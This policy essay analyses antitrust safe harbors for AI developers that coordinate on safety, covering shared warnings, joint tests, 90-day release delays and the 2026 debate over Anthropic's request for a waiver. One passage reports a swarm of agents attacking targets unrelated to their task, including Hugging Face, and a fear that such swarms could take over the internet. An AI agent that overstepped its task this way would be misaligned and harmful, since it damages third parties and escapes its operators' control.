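Several proposals would protect only cooperation that leaves each company free to sell its models. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026) asked the agencies for safe harbors for research, safety testing, technical standards and joint work on data centers. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, worries that uncertainty will lead companies to give up projects that would have benefited the public. But he would exclude naked agreements on output, so the 90-day agreement would probably not qualify.

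Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) urged the agencies to declare that cooperation on AI safety is "not only allowed, but also expected". Its proposal would exclude coordinated delay, because it says cooperation should not affect prices, output or the intensity of competition.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked for a safe harbor that covers a broad range of safety problems. It argues that the 2014 statement deals with technical details such as internet addresses and does not adequately cover attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or poison its training data. It also wants to include hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. That seems unwise, because competition already gives developers a reason to fix hallucinations. Customers can notice them and switch to a better model. Customers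 have much less power over the risk of biological weapons, because most potential victims have no dealings with the developer.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), by the legal research institute LawAI, considers a wider range of agreements. Developers might account to each other for their computing power, agree on how fast to increase the size of training runs, or all pause when one of them finds a dangerous capability. LawAI regards such agreements as a temporary and imperfect substitute for government oversight, which would be easier to enforce and which companies could not opt out of. If LawAI is right, Congress should reconsider the safe harbor once it has created a capable regulator.

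Felstead would protect pauses too, but under tighter conditions. He suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. Companies would have to agree on these limits through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process, and only in response to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model. The 90-day agreement could probably meet these conditions, but a general agreement to train models more slowly probably could not. Felstead's version would be harder to abuse, but it would not help developers who think the race itself is the danger.

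### Motives or conditions?

A purpose test lets a court punish companies that use safety as an excuse. The Law Reform Institute's draft bill of May 2025, which Felstead supports, would protect an exchange of information or assistance "for the purpose of preventing, investigating, or mitigating a frontier model risk". Schiff and Banks require an "exclusive" purpose, with a small allowance for other purposes. Their version better excludes disguised collusion, but it creates more doubt about whether a sincere delay is protected if it also saves the companies money.

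Either version requires a judge to work out why executives acted as they did. A statute could instead protect conduct that meets conditions a judge can check. It could require, for example, that an independent laboratory ran the test, that the model failed, and that the delay ended after 90 days or when the developer fixed the problem. The companies' motives would then matter much less. However, developers could design a test they knew every new model would fail, and a fixed list of tests might miss a danger nobody had foreseen.

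Someone therefore has to judge the test. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert views on cooperation among AI developers, objected that the antitrust agencies have neither the remit nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition. The expert added that doing so for AI would invite the same treatment for other social goals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute suggests that the antitrust agencies work with cybersecurity and technical agencies. If technical officials approved the test in advance, an antitrust court would only need to decide whether the model had failed it.

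### Notice, approval or supervision

Technical warnings are the best candidates for protection without advance notice to officials. They go out of date quickly, and a judge can later compare what a company said with the risk it was warning about. Officials have more reason to review a coordinated delay before it begins, because it harms customers from the day it starts.

A company can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department responds with a business review letter, which says that it does not presently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that AI developers have not asked because the department might decline to answer, and they would then be less certain than before and would have drawn attention to themselves. One of the Chamber's experts wanted the agencies to give "prompt (!) responses", which would let developers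 learn the government's view of a particular test and threshold without waiting for general guidelines.

Brookings favors continuing supervision. Under its proposal, companies and civil society would write safety standards together through an official process. Customers would have reasons to reward companies that exceed the standards, and overseers would check compliance and penalize violations. The proposal cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry body that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC, and a similar body that writes rules to prevent blackouts under a federal energy regulator.

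Under government-supervised coordination, an agency can reject a bad industry rule. If Congress gave an AI regulator that power, courts might also be more willing to infer antitrust immunity, as they did for stock exchanges' fixed commission rates. But Congress would have to create the regulator, and the regulator would need staff who understand frontier models.

Supervision matters because industries sometimes put commercial rules into their safety codes. For example, the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which Brookings praises, once contained a ban on price competition that the Supreme Court struck down.

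### How much protection?

Felstead's amendment would extend two of the research act's protections, rule-of-reason review and limited damages, to safety pauses. This would be a fairly modest change to antitrust law, and customers could still recover what a bad agreement had cost them. But the act guarantees rule-of-reason review only to companies that make or carry out a contract, so it would do little to protect two researchers who share information by phone.

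To protect a delay, the amendment would also have to tell courts to count the prevention of catastrophic harm as a benefit. Otherwise, the developers could still lose under the rule of reason because of *Professional Engineers*. The Chamber's expert opposed this kind of weighing by courts. A full exemption avoids it because Congress itself decides that certain conduct is worth protecting.

The Law Reform Institute's draft would exempt developers from antitrust damages for a protected exchange, but the Justice Department and the FTC could still seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct that would have been illegal without the exemption. The Schiff–Banks bill gives the attorney general narrower grounds for stopping a sincere delay. The institute's version protects customers better, while the bill gives developers more assurance that a change of administration will not end their agreement.

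Some lawyers think developers need less new protection than this. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the law already gives them more room to work together on safety than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The argument is more convincing for shared warnings and joint tests than for agreements to delay.

### Members and records

A safe harbor open to every developer would get warnings to the companies that most need them. Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Abbott would deny protection to groups that exclude others without a technical or investment reason. But a group with many members is more likely to leak a method for making a pathogen, and if every developer joins a delay, customers have no other supplier. Congress could open information sharing to any company that meets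 published security standards, and limit protection for a delay to companies whose models are dangerous enough to need one.

Developers can easily justify keeping their methods secret, but keeping the agreement itself secret makes abuse harder to detect. They could publish their names, the kind of danger, the maximum delay and the name of the laboratory, and give the rest only to officials. Customers would then know there was an agreement to challenge, so developers would face more lawsuits. News of a failed test might also attract people who want the dangerous model. Developers could reduce that risk by publishing the general agreement immediately and each failed test only after the delay had ended.

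ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes levels of protection that depend on how sensitive the information is. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, would give companies the most freedom to share data that are combined, anonymous or old. As a starting point, it wants the agencies to restore a 1996 safety zone for health care, which let hospitals exchange price and cost data if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old and at least five hospitals contributed to each figure. These conditions work for wages or prices, but an urgent warning about an AI model can't wait three months, and three frontier developers are too few for anonymity to offer much protection.

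Developers can protect urgent information in other ways. Abbott suggests firewalls between research and sales staff, independent administrators, and "clean rooms", where only approved people can see sensitive material. An administrator could learn that a model had failed and tell competitors how to check for the same problem, without revealing the developer's name or release date.

### An expiry date

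The Modernization Commission wanted exemptions to expire so that Congress would have to review them. An expiry date is especially useful for AI because a list of dangerous capabilities may be out of date within a few years. But the cybersecurity law has lapsed twice, and a developer in the middle of a joint delay would have far more to lose from a lapse than a company that shares warnings. Congress could solve this by keeping the protection in place for any delay that began before the exemption expired.

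The Chamber also preferred guidance because, as one expert pointed out, agencies can amend or withdraw it more easily than Congress can change a statute. The disadvantage is that companies can lose guidance they rely on, as they did when the 2000 guidelines were withdrawn without a replacement. A later administration could just as easily withdraw an AI safe harbor issued as guidance.

### Who keeps the right to sue?

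Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a statutory exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be enough. Just Security's writers agree that guidance would help, but they want legislation because guidance would not stop customers or states from suing. States may well sue. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia sent the agencies a joint comment in the 2026 inquiry, and the law firm Wiley described state attorneys general as "increasingly active antitrust enforcers" in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026).

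Even the two federal agencies can disagree. LawAI notes that the FTC won an injunction against the chipmaker Qualcomm, but the Justice Department supported Qualcomm on appeal, partly on national security grounds. The appeals court suspended the injunction and later overturned it. Guidance on AI would therefore be much more useful if both agencies signed it.

A statute can prevent these conflicts by overriding state antitrust law and letting only one official challenge a protected agreement. This gives developers the most certainty, but customers depend on that official to protect them. An attorney general who supported a delay might ignore evidence that the agreement had become a cartel. Allowing private suits for actual damages would preserve an independent check without the threat of treble damages. States could keep the right to seek an injunction in federal court under the same federal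 standard, so developers would not have to satisfy fifty different laws.

### Three designs for the 90-day agreement

Under **enforcement guidance**, the Justice Department and the FTC would announce that they do not normally challenge a delay of up to 90 days after a model fails an independent test. Under an **exemption on notice**, developers would use the procedure in the Schiff–Banks bill. **Advance approval with supervision** would require a new law or an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. In one version, Congress would pass a new law with the deadlines from the 2006 law on medical countermeasures, and officials would check each failed test after approving the agreement.

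Suppose a developer finds on Tuesday that its new model can help someone make a biological weapon. Two competitors plan to release similar models on Friday, and the three companies have no agreement yet. With guidance, they could sign one on Wednesday, but their lawyers would have to accept the risk of a class action. With an exemption that takes effect on notice, they could file on Wednesday and have a defense from then on. With advance approval, they might wait three to five weeks, and the competitors' models would already be on sale. Approval would work much better if the three had obtained it before anything went wrong, because officials would then only have to check the failed test.

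Suppose the same companies want to delay an expensive new model until their customers have renewed their contracts, so they choose a test they know the model will fail. Guidance would not protect them from lawsuits by customers who found out. Under the bill, they should lose their defense for the same reason, but the secret notice might keep customers from finding out. Officials with the power to approve the agreement would have the best chance of rejecting the test at the start. But if the companies fooled them, the approval could make it harder for customers to win compensation.

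The table assumes that both statutes clearly override state antitrust law, and that a court has found a loss of $60 million.

| | Enforcement guidance | Exemption on notice | Advance approval with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest supporters | Most of the Chamber's experts | Schiff, Banks and Just Security's writers | Brookings for supervision, LawAI for section 708 as one option |
| Subscribers and businesses | Can sue for treble damages and an injunction | Can sue, but lose if the developers prove notice, good faith and purpose | Can sue, but lose if the developers followed the approved terms |
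| State attorneys general | Can sue under federal or state law | Face the same defense as subscribers | Face the same defense as subscribers |
| Federal agencies | Can change their policy and sue | The attorney general can seek an injunction on limited grounds | Can end the approval, and sue over conduct outside it |
| What the developers owe | $180 million if they lose | Nothing if the defense succeeds, $180 million if it fails | Nothing for approved conduct, treble damages for anything else |
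| Foreign authorities | Can still act | Can still act | Can still act |

A startup that lost business because of an approved agreement might also sue the government, arguing that the approval was unlawful. If it won, the court could cancel the approval. The statute should say whether the developers would still be protected for what they did under the agreement before the ruling, because approval would be worth much less to them otherwise.

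Congress could combine the two statutory designs by protecting a delay for three weeks once developers give notice and requiring approval for anything longer. Developers could then act in an emergency while officials examined their evidence. In the earlier example, where a delay costs subscribers $20 million a month, a sham that officials stopped after three weeks would cost subscribers about $14 million instead of $60 million. Congress would also have to decide what happens if officials do not answer in time. If the delay continued, companies could restrain competition without review, but if it ended, a dangerous model could reach the market because an understaffed office missed a deadline.

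## Why is an exemption for AI companies contested?

Even a well-designed safe harbor would have many opponents. Some doubt that AI is as dangerous as its developers say. Others take the danger seriously but do not want the companies that build AI to decide together how fast it develops. Both groups spoke up in the second half of 2026, after Anthropic offered to join a pause and then asked for an antitrust waiver.

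### From an offer to a request

Anthropic made the offer in June, in its essay *When AI builds itself*. The essay is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. By then, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. The company did not think full self-improvement was inevitable, but warned that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. It therefore wanted the world to have the option of a verified pause.

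Anthropic admitted that verification would be very hard. Developers can hide a training run much more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but they needed decades to build the methods and the trust. Anthropic did not list a change in antitrust law among its conditions. Felstead replied later that month that the legal difficulty comes before any of these design questions.

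Anthropic also wanted binding rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (10 June 2026) described Dario Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slowdown. Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. Two developments had since convinced him that a slowdown was needed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face. He feared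 that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

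The waiver he wanted was narrow. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it would let competitors hold safety conversations, and that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part. But permission to discuss a limit on progress would not protect companies that then agreed on one, so an agreement would need a broader exemption than this waiver. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, a statement the *Buist* plaintiffs later emphasized.

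An American waiver would also leave European law in place. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so AI developers could not get the kind of clearance the oil companies received in 1983. The Commission has since written one mild safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors, but it covers only sustainability standards.

### How officials replied

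Some of Anthropic's critics had already rejected its plans for regulation. In August, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to any agency that would approve models, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with long lines. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he argued models would wait in a queue for approval while China adopted no such constraints. His objection concerned a regulator and did not directly address the later request for a waiver.

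Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson did not name Anthropic. He said he was giving his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the government's AI policy.

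*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Senate Republicans criticized the idea on the same day. But Republicans in Congress were divided, since Banks and Latta had introduced their exemption bill only two months earlier. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and his joint commitment with the companies in September includes no delay or waiver.

A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general took a different position from both Sacks and Amodei. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that they urged Congress to pass AI safety and transparency laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. They wanted the regulation that Sacks opposed, but seem to have shared Ferguson's suspicion of special protection.

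The administration's best-known reply came in October, when it called the companies' request "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. That request was larger than the one in Amodei's essay. According to Law360, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. An official could reject that exemption and still accept a waiver for safety conversations, but the administration had apparently not offered such a waiver by early December.

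Anthropic has changed its approach more than the administration has. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, accept tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and would govern the pace of the frontier in general. In September, Amodei had described his second step as companies coordinating with government support, but he now described it as governments and industry governing the pace together. He called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which is less favorable to a pause than the June essay was. If Congress wrote the speed limits into law, companies would not need an exemption to obey them.

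### Can one company slow down alone?

Supporters of an exemption argue that a company achieves little by slowing down alone. Suppose one developer could release a dangerous model in March and two others could release similar models in April. If only the first developer waits three months, the public is exposed to such a model one month later than it would have been, compared with three months later if all three wait. If a fourth developer stays outside the agreement and releases a similar model in May, the delay falls to two months.

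This argument is strong for a delay but weaker for less burdensome safety measures. Altman promised to match Anthropic's access for evaluators within about a day, without a contract between them. Amodei himself believes that good practices spread through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

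The case for coordination is more convincing for the pace of development than for testing or transparency. A company may lose its lead if it develops models more slowly, but hosting an embedded evaluator hardly affects its business. Amodei also thinks that the leading company has the most influence over the others, so a leader that slowed down alone might lose some of its power to improve their behavior.

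Opponents reply that coordination among American companies would be futile too, because Chinese developers would continue. Supporters of the Schiff–Banks bill cite estimates that the American lead is roughly four to seven months, which is long enough for one 90-day delay but not for several in a row. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two", considerably longer than that, but he argued that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the lead.

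That could be true if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models, since slower American progress would give them less to copy, but not if they can make the same progress independently. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal for a verified pause "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". An American antitrust exemption would remove only the obstacles that American law creates.

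### Does antitrust law stop useful cooperation?

The second argument for an exemption is that companies avoid useful cooperation because their lawyers are unsure whether it is legal. Felstead has made this case in detail, and one opponent in the Chamber of Commerce's survey conceded that fear of legal trouble might discourage conduct that is good for competition.

However, lawyers evidently did not stop all contact, since Stan reports that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks before confirming it in September. The companies may have avoided the most useful subjects, as the Frontier Model Forum's members avoided distillation, but outsiders cannot tell. The *Buist* suit followed three days after the confirmation and will probably make other companies more cautious whether or not the plaintiffs win.

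The two sides are also often discussing different agreements. Amodei asked for protection for conversations, and Miller argues that existing law already gives the companies some room to hold them. Amodei's opponents warned about a coordinated slowdown, which existing law leaves very little room for. Treating the two separately would narrow the dispute, because Congress could protect warnings without accepting any of the arguments for slowing AI down.

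### Would an exemption protect the largest companies?

Ferguson objects to combining regulation with an exemption. Regulation can make it more expensive to enter the market, and an exemption would let the companies already there compete less with each other. A startup could normally take customers from incumbents that had slowed down, but not while it was still waiting for a license.

Chen gives the example of a 40-person lab that cannot afford the testing and paperwork that a company with thousands of engineers can handle. The article adds that neither the September accord nor the current bills seem to adjust their requirements to a company's size. That claim is too strong, because the FRONTIER Act would require safety frameworks from large developers, and California's SB 53 already limits its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

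Amodei has cited such thresholds in Anthropic's defense. He says the company tries to support rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones, even though this hurts its own business. He would also prefer a slowdown that limits only the best models and lets other companies catch up.

A slowdown could preserve or reduce the leading developer's advantage, depending on its design. If every developer had to improve at the same limited rate, the leader would stay ahead. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, the leader would lose some of its advantage. Under an exemption, the companies that negotiated the agreement would choose between these designs, and the leader would have an obvious reason to prefer limiting everyone, although a statute could require that the limit apply only to the most capable models.

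The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares AI safety rules to a system in which the makers of new drugs design the approval process for generics and make it so expensive that no generic reaches the market. The comparison fits a binding rule better than an exemption, which by itself would leave outsiders free to release whatever they liked. Incumbents could still harm a startup, however, if the exemption let them jointly refuse to supply it with computing power.

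Some critics also doubt Anthropic's motives because of the June essay's timing. Scientific American reported that the essay appeared days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and that skeptics saw a possible business strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Amodei was worried about the dangers but not enough to delay the share sale.

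These are good reasons to want evidence from outside the company, but they do not show whether the danger is real. A company can profit from a warning that is true. It can also be sincerely mistaken, and an agreement based on that mistake would cost customers as much as one based on a lie.

### Would regulation be better?

Many opponents of an exemption want the government to decide how fast AI should develop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it. He thinks the public cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei's has "the vague shape of a good idea" but that its details don't work.

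Karpf's main example is the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. He argues that supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator such as METR can report that a company broke a promise, but cannot fine it. Companies could instead write penalties into a contract with each other, but that would increase their antitrust risk.

Felstead, who supports a safe harbor, also thinks a binding statute would be the cleanest solution, and he does not want AI companies to have a general exemption from antitrust law. He and Karpf disagree mainly about what to do while Congress has not passed such a statute. An exemption might reduce risk in the meantime, but it might also make regulation less likely if members of Congress came to believe that the companies had the problem under control.

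In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and instead propose a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Amodei's request had tied safety talks to special protection, but under this proposal companies could start talking without getting that protection first. The proposal is also explicitly temporary, so private coordination would not permanently replace government.

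Under existing law, AI companies could discuss technical warnings and tests, but they could not safely agree to a binding joint delay. Hanley and Rao's approach will therefore appeal most to people who think only a government should impose a delay, and least to people who expect a dangerous model before the US government has new leaders.

Sacks would also reject regulation, because he worries about delays and about China. Fortune replies that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but a rule that protects the public can still slow an industry down, and how serious the delay is depends on how quickly officials can test a model. If officials refuse both regulation and an exemption, developers can only restrain themselves unilaterally, make voluntary promises to the government, and cooperate as far as their lawyers allow.

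### What the Chamber's experts said

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published its survey of antitrust experts on 17 November. The Chamber assembled the group itself and described its members as "preeminent experts" from "across a wide political spectrum". It published anonymous extracts from their answers, but did not say how many people answered or how many held each view.

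The Chamber offered two answers to a question about competing AI firms that "agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities". The first was that no exemption is necessary because existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. The second was that "an exemption or guidance" is necessary because such agreements carry obvious legal risk. At least one expert who chose the second answer wanted guidance but strongly opposed an exemption.

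The extracts contain several reasons for the group's general preference for guidance over an exemption, and some dissent:

- One expert wanted regulation in advance, because the major developers had shown that they lack the incentives to keep AI safe.
- Another thought a standard-setting organization could handle safety under existing law.
- A third warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, as the makers of steel conduit did in *Allied Tube*.
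- A fourth doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption, but also lacked confidence in today's antitrust agencies.
- At least one would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid "a slippery slope".

The experts also disagreed about the law. One thought the rule of reason could accommodate legitimate cooperation. Another pointed out that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition. If the second expert is right, guidance could not protect a joint delay in a private lawsuit. Some respondents may consider that a good result.

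The survey is useful as a collection of arguments by specialists. It also suggests that supporters of an exemption have not persuaded many of the people the Chamber consults, but it provides no basis for estimating what share of antitrust experts oppose an exemption. Because the respondents' expertise is in competition, their answers are also weak evidence about how dangerous AI is or whether a delay would help.

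### Facts and authority

Better evidence could narrow parts of this dispute. Scientific American quotes one skeptic of the June essay as saying, "I don't really see the cause for concern", while Amodei fears that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. Independent evaluators inside the companies could help show who is closer to the truth, and they need no antitrust exemption. Developers could also test whether their legal fears are justified by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan. If the department quickly approved several plans, the argument that companies need a new law just to share warnings would weaken.

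Who should have the power to slow AI down is not an empirical question. Under *Professional Engineers*, the default in American law is that companies must compete unless Congress exempts them. The people in this dispute disagree about whether and how to change that default.

| Who would control the pace | Who favors this | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, under competition | Sacks, who opposes an AI regulator | A cautious company may only lose its place to a less cautious one |
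| Companies together, with the government's permission | Amodei in September | The companies' interests may differ from the public's |
| Government, through binding rules | The 26 state attorneys general for safety rules, and Amodei in November for speed limits | Congress has not passed such a law, and the president opposes a slowdown |

Someone could accept every factual claim in Amodei's September essay and still oppose the waiver because they think a few executives should not decide for everyone else whether to slow down. Amodei partly agrees. He wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slowdown would leave more time for public debate. But if companies used a waiver to agree on a slowdown, the public would have its say only after the companies had made the initial decision.
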